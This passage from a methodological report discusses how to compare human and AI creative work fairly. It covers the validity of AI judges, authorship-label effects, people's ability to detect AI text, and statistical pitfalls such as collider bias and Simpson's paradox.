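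| Rater removed | Removed rater's correlation with the other two | AI's correlation with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Rater 2 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Rater 3 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The AI does at least as well as each person. With only five stories, this could easily be luck, so a real test needs more works and a measure of the uncertainty.

This test can be roughly applied to the figures from Lyu and colleagues. They report a reliability of 0.45 for a single rater, which implies that each person's marks should correlate at about 0.53 with the average of the other two raters. The models' combined marks should correlate at about 0.47 with an average of two raters, so by this estimate the models did slightly worse than a human rater.

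Addis and colleagues found a better result for AI judges, using 30 works by professionals in creative industries from an experiment in Strasbourg in 2015 and 2016. The works were ten drawings that had to include three triangles, three squares and three circles, ten ways to get from 27 to 6, and ten stories containing ten given words. The four human judges were two master's students, a postdoctoral researcher and a professional artist with experience in theatre and film. The researchers replaced each judge in turn with ChatGPT and recalculated agreement, measured by Cronbach's alpha. It did not fall on any of the three tasks, even when they used the ChatGPT run least consistent with the others.

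This is evidence in favour of AI judges, but the test was lenient. It used only ten works per task. ChatGPT's runs barely differed, so the least consistent run was almost the same as the best one. The human judges also agreed poorly about the stories. Removing one of them raised alpha from 0.63 to 0.69, so replacing that judge with almost anyone who broadly shared the others' taste would have improved agreement.

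Cronbach's alpha also ignores constant differences in strictness. ChatGPT gave systematically higher scores than the human judges, but this did not lower its measured agreement with them. Addis and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may be more inclusive, but it could simply be too lenient. They recommend using AI for early screening and leaving people in charge where context and accountability matter.

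Calderon and colleagues' *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a statistical test of whether an AI can replace human raters. The test leaves out each human rater in turn and checks, for each work, whether the AI or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters. A significance test then shows whether the AI did well enough compared with the omitted rater, with some allowance for the AI's lower cost. The AI passes overall if it meets this standard for at least half of the human raters.

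That procedure requires the same people to rate every work, which rarely happens in large studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its program draws a random sample of the works, with repeats allowed, and picks at least three human ratings for each. It calculates how well these ratings agree, replaces one rating per work with the AI's, and calculates the agreement again. It repeats this process many times.

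Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. The AI may increase disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha, by up to 10%. If the human ratings have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and may rise by 0.06, so alpha must stay above 0.34 when the AI's ratings are included. The AI passes if it does so in at least 95% of the samples.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%). Using the best of several prompts for each combination raised the pass rate to 47%, but that figure is optimistic because they chose the prompts after seeing the results. Success depended mainly on the task, so passing one creativity test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. About 100 works were often enough, ten times as many as Addis and colleagues had per task.

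The test is meaningful only if people agree to some extent, and Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2. Agreement on some creative work falls below that level, as it did for several of the professional designs in Hopkins and colleagues' benchmark. Passing the test also doesn't show that the ratings are right, because people and the AI may make the same mistakes.

### Comparing human and AI work with an AI judge

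An AI judge that can replace a human rater on human work may still be unsuitable for comparing people with AI. Every idea in Lyu and colleagues' study and every work in Addis and colleagues' came from a person, so the results give no information about how these judges would treat AI work. The judge's verdict on such a comparison contains two possible errors:

AI's lead according to the judge = AI's lead according to people + (judge's error on AI work − judge's error on human work)

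Equal errors cancel out, but generosity towards AI work alone goes entirely into AI's lead, and correlations within human work cannot reveal it.

The errors can be large. In Orwig and Beaty's data, each model rated AI images at least 0.28 points above people's average and sketches at least 0.76 points below it. Compared with the human ratings, the models' ratings would therefore favour the AI images over the sketches by more than one point on a five-point scale. The exact gap is uncertain because different panels rated the two sets. In Domanti and colleagues' experiment, where the same people rated both groups, GPT-4o as judge shifted the result by about 0.8 points in its own favour, and length accounted for much of that shift.

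When AI judges rank human work and AI work separately, their ranking of the AI work can also be less accurate. Modarres and colleagues compared the marks of seven AI judges with those of five people on 100 human texts and 100 by GPT-3.5.

| Quality | Average correlation, human texts | Average correlation, AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
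| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Agreement on originality was equally good for human and AI texts, but agreement on overall creativity was much weaker for the AI texts, possibly because they differed less in quality. The 0.34 for human texts would have been a poor predictor of the judges' accuracy on the AI texts.

People may have their own preferences, so a gap between human and AI judges doesn't always mean that the AI is wrong. In *The Effects of (Dis)similarities Between the Creator and the Assessor* (op 't Hof, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 60 students and 60 runs of ChatGPT 3.5 and the Chinese model Kimi rated the same 16 stories. The students rated human stories as more original but showed no preference on appropriateness. The AI judges rated AI stories as more appropriate but showed no preference on originality. With only 16 stories, the results may depend on which ones the researchers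 picked. Later sections cover how authorship labels affect human and AI judges, and a larger comparison of 200 stories.

Researchers can measure an AI judge's errors on human and AI work by having people rate a random sample of each without knowing which is which. Suppose the judge scores human stories 0.1 points too high on average and AI stories 0.6 points too high. The researchers should then subtract 0.5 points from the AI's lead. If they sample 50 stories of each kind and the judge's errors typically vary by 0.8 points from story to story, the correction is uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction, enough to change the winner of a close comparison. They would also need to repeat the check whenever they changed the model, the prompt or the kind of work.

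## When raters recognise or are told that AI wrote the work

Checking an AI judge against people works only if the people judge the work itself, and they may not if they know or suspect who made it. Telling raters who wrote a story may change their marks, which is a label effect. If the researcher hides the author but raters work it out from the style, the blinding has failed. Label effects are fairly easy to measure, because a researcher can put different labels on the same text, but the effect of failed blinding is harder to measure because researchers can't randomly assign raters' guesses.

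### The same passages under swapped labels

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) retells 99 times a trivial story about a man on a bus, in styles including a dream and a Cockney monologue. For *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of these versions in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. GPT-4 received only a plain version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction.

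Each of 556 people then compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group wasn't told who wrote the passages, another was told correctly, and a third saw the labels swapped, with GPT-4's passage credited to Queneau. Thirteen AI models did the same task. The table shows how often GPT-4's passage was chosen.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
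|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

In Haverals and Martin's study, the preference for human writing came more from the labels than from the texts. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage slightly more often than Queneau's. True labels lowered GPT-4's share by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2, for a total pro-human bias of 13.7. If Haverals and Martin had used only true labels, they would have reported a tie.

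The readers judged how well a passage matched a style, not how creative it was. The labels also contrasted a famous author with a machine, so part of the 13.7 points may come from respect for Queneau. Haverals and Martin tried other wordings on the models, but not on the human readers, including "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and the models' bias hardly changed.

All 13 models were more biased than the people were on average. The bias also extended beyond GPT-4's writing. When 14 models judged passages written by all 14, they chose an AI passage 39.9% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written and 65.7% of the time when it was labelled as human-written.

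The models also changed their standards to suit the label. One of Queneau's exercises bans the letter "e". Wright's version obeys the rule and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs under its true label and in 23 of 36 under the human label, and GPT-4o mini praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often under the human label (6 of 33) than under its true label (12 of 31). These groups are small, but it makes sense that readers would keep applying a rule they can check.

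An AI judge may therefore favour AI work when the prompt doesn't name the author, as GPT-4o did with the uses it had suggested for a shoe and a fork, but mark AI work down when the prompt does. Researchers can avoid this label effect by leaving authorship out of the prompt.

### Labels on whole stories

*Bot or not*, a 2026 paper in *Judgment and Decision Making* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, tested people who read a story without a rival version beside it, as most readers do. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The researchers told some readers that a person had written the story and others that AI had, regardless of who had written it.

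Readers rated ChatGPT's stories about 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than human-written ones, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Ratings rose by about another 3% when readers believed a person had written the story. AI stories presented as human work therefore received the highest ratings, the finding that The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports first.

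If the label affects human stories in the same way, telling every reader who wrote each story would have cut ChatGPT's lead in quality from about 6% to about 3%. The evidence for the label effect is stronger than the evidence for the lead, because the same stories appeared under both labels. The 6% lead depends on three human stories and three AI ones, and a different choice of human authors could have changed it. The size of the label effect also depends on the readers, since those with a better opinion of AI gave higher marks to stories labelled as AI.

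A much larger project reached a similar conclusion. A team that included Manav Raj of the University of Pennsylvania ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Everyone read text by ChatGPT, but the researchers told only some of them that AI wrote it. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, where one of the researchers works. The team tried poetry and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and characters who were people, aliens, animals or robots. They also made the AI seem more human and presented the text as a collaboration. None of these changes reliably reduced the label's effect.

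If the average mark is 3.5 on a five-point scale, the 6.2% penalty is about 0.2 points and the 3% penalty in the Villanova experiment is about 0.1.

ChatGPT wrote every sample in those 16 experiments, so they can't show how an AI label affects human work. Haoran Chu and colleagues tested this in an earlier experiment and found that readers marked down stories they believed were by AI, whether or not a person had written them (University of Florida, *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, 2024).

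The effect of an AI label may depend on genre. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that the label made readers less absorbed in contemporary fiction but made no difference for science fiction, where a machine author may seem less out of place.

The label may also affect people's ratings of a work more than the time or money they will spend on it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a short story labelled as human or AI work, then asked how much money and effort they would spend to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments but not their reading time or the price they would pay. One explanation is that people can express an opinion about AI by rating a story but not by paying for its ending.

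Whether the penalty is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. A reader can reasonably care that someone lived through the grief in a poem, and some philosophers think creativity requires intention, so Il Foglio's article is too quick to call the preference for human authors an aesthetic prejudice. But the standard definition of creativity concerns the product, so under it the same sentences should get the same mark whoever wrote them. Researchers who compare products therefore need to keep the author's identity from influencing the ratings.

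### How often people recognise AI text

Hiding the author works only if raters can't tell from the text whether AI wrote it. Most people are bad at telling. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious reviewers on Amazon, summarises earlier tests. In six experiments, 4,600 people judged whether AI had written short self-descriptions, and they were right 50% to 52% of the time. Training raised accuracy on text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, only to about 55%.

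In the best-known study of creative work, published in 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, and rated the imitations higher for rhythm and beauty. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied with a paper called *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. His verdict is compatible with the data, because most of the readers had little experience of poetry. Lay readers also preferred amateur poems to professional ones in an earlier study by Lamb and colleagues, which involved no AI.

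Sears and Weisberg also tested whether readers could recognise AI writing. They gave 905 more people two stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and asked which was the human one. About 39% answered correctly in one experiment and 52% in another. The researchers describe this as no better than chance, but 39% is worse than chance. If about half of the 905 people took part in each experiment, it is more than four standard errors below 50%. Readers in that experiment probably noticed a real difference between the stories and drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps by assuming that the story they liked better was the human one.

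Results for other kinds of text vary. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgments of news text from 1,054 people and found that they couldn't reliably recognise the output of any of six models. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a study of written justifications for moral and other choices, people recognised AI writing better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time.

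These averages hide large differences between readers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), people read non-fiction articles, judged who had written them and explained why. Those who often used language models for writing were accurate, while those who rarely or never did were inaccurate but still confident. Similarly, in *Bot or not*, which tested fiction, people who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

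Researchers recruit raters for their knowledge of stories or poems, which does not seem to help them recognise AI writing. But writers who use a chatbot every day might recognise much of its work, even if writers with the same literary training would not have in 2022.

People can also learn to recognise AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. Those told after each pair whether they were right became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Raters on a creativity panel get no such feedback, but many have had practice recognising AI text elsewhere.

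### What gives AI text away

According to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), skilled readers notice phrasing that is too formal, repetitive or mechanically structured, and frequent users of language models may recognise the models' habit of being positive about everything. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad* reports that researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind compared more than 50,000 AI stories with human ones and found that the AI stories explained their themes too much and kept to tidy, single-thread plots. A program using only such storytelling choices, not wording, could tell human from AI stories with a score of about 93%.

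A program trained on thousands of examples got that score, so it doesn't contradict the readers' 39%. The clues are in the text, but most people don't know which ones to use. The Czech readers began with wrong ideas about how rigid and readable AI text would be. Lancaster University's *Text editions*, which describes a set of teaching materials on telling human reviews from AI ones, warns that polish, repetition, detail and punctuation can seem like signs of AI, although human writing contains all of them.

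In tests such as the Alternate Uses Task, length may be the clearest clue that AI wrote an answer, because chatbots' ideas are often several times longer than people's. Repeated ideas may also make raters suspect that one author wrote many of the answers.

### How much a guess can move a comparison

Suppose raters read unlabelled human and AI stories and guess who wrote each one. They guess correctly 70% of the time for both kinds, and they rate a story 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale whenever they suspect AI wrote it.

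average loss for AI stories = 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28

average loss for human stories = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

AI stories lose 0.28 points. Human stories lose 0.12, because raters wrongly suspect that AI wrote some of them. The comparison therefore shifts by 0.16 points against AI, which is more than the 0.12 by which Domanti and colleagues' more original students led ChatGPT-4o, or the 0.14 by which people led the 2023 chatbots in thinking of uses for a ball.

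In general, the shift equals the penalty multiplied by the difference between the share of AI works and the share of human works that raters suspect AI wrote.

| AI works suspected | Human works suspected | Shift against AI, with a penalty of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.08 |

Raters who suspect that AI wrote nearly everything lower all the scores but leave the gap between AI and human work unchanged. Raters who are usually wrong about who wrote a work, like the Villanova readers who were right 39% of the time, shift the comparison in AI's favour. Adding more raters of the same kind does not correct this shift, because it is in their average score.

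The penalty of 0.4 is probably high. The 16 label experiments imply a penalty of 0.2 points, which would make the shift at 70% accuracy only about 0.08. A rater's private suspicion might lower a story's rating less than a label does, since the rater is unsure, or more if the rater feels tricked. The label experiments don't show which, because in all of them the researchers told raters who wrote the work.

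### Asking raters to guess

Researchers can check whether raters recognised AI work by asking them who they think wrote each piece. This question should come after all the ratings, and the instructions before it should not mention AI. In 2025 the fantasy author Mark Lawrence posted eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning writers and some by AI, and asked readers both to rate each story and to say whether AI had written it. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers couldn't reliably tell and preferred the AI stories. But anyone who took the quiz was looking for signs of AI from the first line. Haverals and Martin kept the word "AI" out of everything their unlabelled group saw.

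Researchers should also check how well each rater recognises AI work. If two members of a panel of ten recognise it 95% of the time and the other eight guess at random, the panel's average accuracy is 59%. That average makes the blinding look mostly successful, although it failed for two people. Researchers can easily recalculate the result without those two to see how much they affect it. Raters' confidence is a poor guide to which of them can recognise AI. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, a study from 2024, cites research on faces, artworks, poems and other material in which people felt certain but were right at only about chance level.

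The quality of a work influences whether raters guess that a human or AI wrote it. Statistically correcting the scores by comparing human and AI works separately within each guessed group can therefore give badly wrong results. For example, people who think that AI writes badly will suspect that the bad stories are by AI.

In a hypothetical study, raters score 100 human stories, of which 60 are good and 40 are weak, and 100 AI stories, of which 40 are good and 60 are weak. They give every good story a 4 and every weak one a 2, whoever they think wrote it. Afterwards they guess that people wrote all the good stories and AI wrote all the weak ones.

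| Stories compared | Human average | AI average | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Those guessed to be human | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Those guessed to be AI | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The raters correctly judge whether a person or AI wrote a story 60% of the time. The stories they suspect are by AI score 2 points lower than the rest, but the suspicion itself does not lower the scores. An analyst could mistake the gap for a huge penalty caused by failed blinding. Correcting for it would remove a real difference in quality, and the analyst would report that people and AI are equally good.

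The correction can also create a difference where there is none. Suppose half the stories in each set are good, and 20 of the 50 good AI stories contain a giveaway phrase. Raters suspect every weak story and those 20 good ones. The suspected human stories are all weak and average 2, while the suspected AI stories include the 20 good ones and average about 2.6. AI appears to be ahead, although the two sets are equally good. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it can arise whenever a story's true source and its quality both affect raters' guesses about who wrote it.

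Raters' guesses about which works are AI-written are still worth collecting. If raters suspect human and AI works equally often, suspicion probably had little effect on the average gap in ratings. If they suspect one group more often, researchers know that they have a problem but not how much it changed the gap.

### Changing the texts

Another approach is to remove the clues before anyone rates the work, as Liu and colleagues did by having o3 rewrite every product idea in the same style. This suits short ideas, where the wording matters little. But raters of a poem are mostly judging its wording, so making Queneau and GPT-4 sound alike would remove most of what raters are meant to compare. Editing a story's sentences also doesn't change its plot, so readers who know that AI favours tidy plots and stated morals could still recognise its work.

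Matching length is less intrusive because researchers don't have to edit the texts. They can set the same word limit for everyone before the writing starts, which removes one clue to authorship.

Mixing human and AI works in random order keeps raters from treating a whole batch as AI, but each additional AI text gives them another chance to notice the pattern. Giving each reader a single story, as Sears and Weisberg did, prevents this but requires far more readers. Short sessions are a compromise. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy at recognising AI news fell after about 30 items, but their participants made only about two judgments each on average, so this finding depends on the few who made many. Even if long sessions make AI work harder to recognise, tired raters also judge creativity worse.

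### Crossing labels with true authors

The remaining remedy is to accept that raters will have beliefs about authorship and to vary those beliefs at random. Researchers label each work as human-made for some raters and AI-made for others.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stories | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| AI stories | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Comparing the rows gives the effect of the true author, an AI lead of 0.3. Comparing the columns gives the label effect, 0.2. A study with only true labels would have compared 3.4 with 3.3 and found an AI lead of 0.1. Because labels are assigned at random, good and bad stories are equally likely to carry the AI label, which avoids the problem with raters' own guesses.

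Haverals and Martin's experiment is more useful because it included a third group that saw no labels. This group chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, close to the 54.7% midpoint of the two labelled groups. We would expect this if the unlabelled readers had no strong suspicion about which passage AI wrote, so their blinding probably worked.

The method fails if raters don't believe the labels. A frequent ChatGPT user who reads a typical ChatGPT story marked "written by a human" may ignore the label, or give the story a lower score because the label is false. Researchers can ask afterwards whether raters believed the labels, but excluding those who didn't brings back the earlier problem, since the story's quality may have caused their doubt. The method also deceives raters, so researchers should tell them the truth at the end.

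A panel of ten published poets is too small to split into separate groups for each combination of author and label. A study can avoid the cost of hiring more poets by having every poet rate every poem and varying the labels from poet to poet. Half of the panel would see a given poem labelled as human work, and the other half as AI work.

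## Why readers, formulas and AI judges score the same stories differently

Two studies had people, formulas and AI models score the same short stories, so differences in the writing can't explain why the scores conflict. In the first, readers found human and AI stories about equally creative, while an AI judge gave every AI story full marks. In the second, experts clearly preferred the human stories, while lay readers and AI judges clearly preferred the AI ones.

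### Two hundred stories and three kinds of scorer

For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Alessandro Tutone, Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi randomly selected 100 human stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories Reddit users wrote in response to one another's prompts. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each wrote 20 stories using a separate set of 100 prompts from the collection.

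On a website, 115 people gave 441 ratings, about 2.2 per story, without knowing who had written the stories. Each rating covered 11 qualities on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored the same qualities, each in a separate chat, and repeated the whole process three times. The table shows six of the 11 qualities.

| Quality | Readers: human stories | Readers: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories | AI's lead, readers | AI's lead, judge |
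|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

Readers' creativity ratings did not differ significantly between AI and human stories. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.14 in favor of human stories to about 0.36 in favor of AI stories. Readers rated AI stories significantly higher only on elaboration and authenticity, and both differences narrowly lose significance after a strict correction for running 11 tests.

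Tutone and colleagues also calculated seven scores for each story. The Creativity Index measures how little of the text already appears online, and perplexity measures how hard its wording is to predict. Two others measure the variety of words relative to length and the average distance in meaning between sentences. The last three measure how often the story repeats the same grammatical patterns.

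None of the seven metrics closely matched the readers' ratings. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with their creativity ratings and no more than 0.11 with any of the other ten qualities. Perplexity had weak negative correlations, the strongest of which was −0.23 with effectiveness, so readers slightly preferred predictable prose. The highest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration.

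The judge's marks for the human stories also matched the readers' poorly. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of story pairs that two scorers put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The researchers could not calculate it for the creativity of the AI stories, because the judge gave all of them a 5.

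They conclude that neither the formulas nor the judge can replace readers. This is a little harsh on the judge, since tau usually comes out lower than an ordinary correlation (r). If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to an r of about 0.35, which is weak but about what other AI judges have reached on the overall creativity of human texts.

### Sixty people and sixty models

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) compared stories by 60 people in the UK and 60 models, from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Each person and model wrote stories of up to five sentences around three given words, such as *stamp*, *letter* and *send*. The instructions named the obvious plot and told them to avoid it. The researchers kept 431 stories after removing unusable ones.

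Two graduate students in psychology with creative writing experience, whom the researchers call experts, rated every story from 1 to 5. Ninety-six lay readers rated 273 of the stories, with five readers per story, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 rated all of them. The human raters didn't know who had written the stories. They and the AI judges also guessed whether each story they rated was written by a person or an AI.

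| Raters | Creativity, human stories | Creativity, AI stories | Author guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| Lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |
| AI judges | 2.41 | 4.26 | 71% |

The experts' ratings agreed with the formulas for novelty, surprise and diversity, which all scored the human stories higher. Lay readers and AI judges rated the AI stories higher. Their ratings agreed with the measures of complexity, because the models wrote longer stories with more unusual words and more complex sentences.

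The experts nearly always recognised the AI stories and may have marked them down for that reason. But if the human and AI stories were equally good, this bias would have had to lower an AI story's mark by about 1.4 points to produce the whole gap, roughly seven times the penalty that experiments with authorship labels suggest. Lay readers also recognised most of the AI stories, yet gave them much higher marks than the experts did.

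### Different qualities under the same name

A formula called "novelty" may not measure what a reader means by the word. Ismayilzada and colleagues calculated it by taking the average distance in meaning between a story's main words, subtracting the average for the whole collection, ignoring the sign and doubling the result. If the collection averages 0.60, a story at 0.70 and a story at 0.50 both score 0.20, even though the second story's words are unusually closely related. Their "surprise" formula measures how much this spread of words changes from one sentence to the next, so a plot twist in plain vocabulary might not affect the score.

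Raters hardly separate qualities that researchers ask about separately. The experts' ratings for creativity, originality, surprise and effectiveness correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.89. The AI judges' ratings correlated at 0.92 to 0.99, so asking an AI judge for all four gave little more information than asking for one.

In the 200-story study, readers' overall creativity ratings were most closely related to novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. Those of the AI judge, Llama, were most closely related to elaboration and had no link with surprise. Each story's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its wording was to Llama, correlated negatively with all 11 of the judge's ratings. Llama therefore tended to rate stories with more predictable wording as more original.

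Readers also differ from one another in which features of a story predict their preferences, according to *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025). The study combined five collections, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total. For each reader, a separate model used 17 features of the text to predict which of two stories that reader would prefer. The readers fell into two groups. Most lay readers' choices depended on features such as sentence length, vocabulary and readability, while most experts' choices depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes of mood.

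The researchers conclude that differences between readers largely explain why studies disagree about AI writing. Their data don't fully support this, because lay readers and experts judged AI against different human writers. Lay readers chose AI synopses over those of average writers 58% of the time, while experts chose AI stories over fiction from *The New Yorker* 2% of the time. The comparison by Ismayilzada and colleagues is cleaner, since experts and lay readers rated work from the same pool.

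### Wording and ideas

Most of the formulas score only a story's wording, while a reader who gives it a single mark also judges its plot and characters, so we would expect the two scores to correlate weakly. The near-zero correlation for the Creativity Index fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody in the 200-story study reworded a story while keeping its plot.

Another possible explanation is that the web collection Tutone and colleagues searched contains some of the human stories, which had been online for years. Such copies push a story's Creativity Index towards zero unless researchers remove them first. The index's inventors did this, but the 200-story study's method description includes no such step. Even a few dozen falsely low scores could hide a real relationship.

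In the study with 60 models, the AI stories repeated both wording and ideas. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories, while the most common five-word phrases in the human stories appeared twice. The AI stories also covered far fewer themes and were often about magical transformations or mysterious transactions.

### One story or the whole set

The two experts each read all 431 stories, about half of them by AI, so they had many chances to tire of repeated elements such as bustling cities and magical stamps. The lay readers averaged about 14 stories each, and readers in the 200-story study averaged fewer than four.

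The formula that best predicted the experts' ratings also compares each story with the whole set, giving a higher score to a story that differs from the others written around the same three words. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from how much each rater had read rather than from taste. The second study can't separate these explanations, because the people with more writing experience were also the ones who read every story.

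### Different use of the scale

When the top of the scale cuts off a judge's scores, both the ranking of the stories and the measured gap between human and AI work change, which doesn't happen when a judge is merely lenient. Suppose a judge would give four stories 4.2, 4.9, 5.6 and 6.3, but the scale stops at 5. With the cap and rounding to whole numbers, the marks are 4, 5, 5 and 5, so the best three stories tie.

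Llama marked human stories 1.74 points above the readers' average for creativity and AI stories 1.73 points above, so in raw points it favoured neither group. It scored AI stories higher than human ones by about as much as readers did, and this gap is statistically significant only because Llama's marks hardly vary. The claim that Llama strongly favours AI work is therefore well supported for novelty, where its gap was more than half a point larger than the readers', but not for creativity. The 5-point maximum may be hiding a preference for AI stories in the creativity marks.

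Other judges err in the opposite direction. In their study of four creativity measures, Lu, Liu and colleagues counted a plot as creative if an AI judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only 3 of the 300 plots passed, all written by people, so the judge missed 147 of the 150 human plots. Human plots had clearly higher average scores from an AI judge in the same study, which shows that a strict threshold can hide a difference visible in the averages.

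Differences in scale use can't explain why experts and lay readers disagreed in the second study, though. Both groups used the middle of the scale, but one scored the human stories higher and the other scored the AI stories higher.

### Pooling human and AI stories

To find out what a panel rewards, researchers often correlate its ratings with a computed score across all the stories. Including both human and AI stories in the calculation can change the answer completely. In this invented example, a formula scores six stories, and lay readers and experts rate them from 1 to 5.

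| Story | Author | Formula | Lay readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B | Human | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| C | Human | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| D | AI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| E | AI | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| F | AI | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Both panels rank the human stories in the same order as the formula does, and they do the same for the AI stories (r = 1 for each panel within each group). The panels differ only in whether they prefer the human or the AI stories. Because of this difference, the formula's correlation across all six stories is −0.48 with the lay readers and 0.96 with the experts. An analyst who saw only those two figures would wrongly conclude that experts reward what the formula measures and lay readers dislike it.

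Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with simplified figures for graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, the university accepted 84% of men and 78% of women, but both faculties accepted women at a higher rate. One accepted 91% of men and 97% of women, and the other 20% of men and 33% of women. Women had the lower overall rate because a larger share of them applied to the faculty that rejected most people. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) describes a similar reversal in text evaluation, where accuracy and smoothness can rise together across a whole collection of translations but trade off among translations of the same sentence.

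In their study with 60 models, Ismayilzada and colleagues concluded that experts reward diversity and surprise, while lay readers and AI judges reward complexity. They used six computed scores to predict each panel's creativity ratings. The analysis pooled human and AI stories without a term for who wrote them, which weakens the conclusion.

A useless formula could give every human story 1 and every AI story 0. If we assume equal numbers of human and AI stories, we can use the published averages and spreads to work out how its scores would correlate with each panel's ratings.

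| Panel | Correlation with the useless formula | Published coefficient for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Lay readers | −0.61 | −0.32 |
| AI judges | −0.81 | −0.58 |

The two columns contain different kinds of numbers, so their sizes aren't comparable, but their signs and order match. Any score that tends to separate human from AI stories would produce this pattern. The experts may well value diversity, but the data would look much the same if they preferred the human stories for some other reason.

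The same doubt applies to the finding by Saakyan and colleagues that GPT-5's count of novel expressions predicts experts' preferences. Every pair in that test had one text by a trained writer and one by an AI. In a second test, members of the public chose between two AI texts, and the link was much weaker. An increase of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of a text being preferred by 1.24, compared with 1.88 in the first test. The raters differed as well as the texts, so pooling human and AI writing is only one possible reason for the drop.

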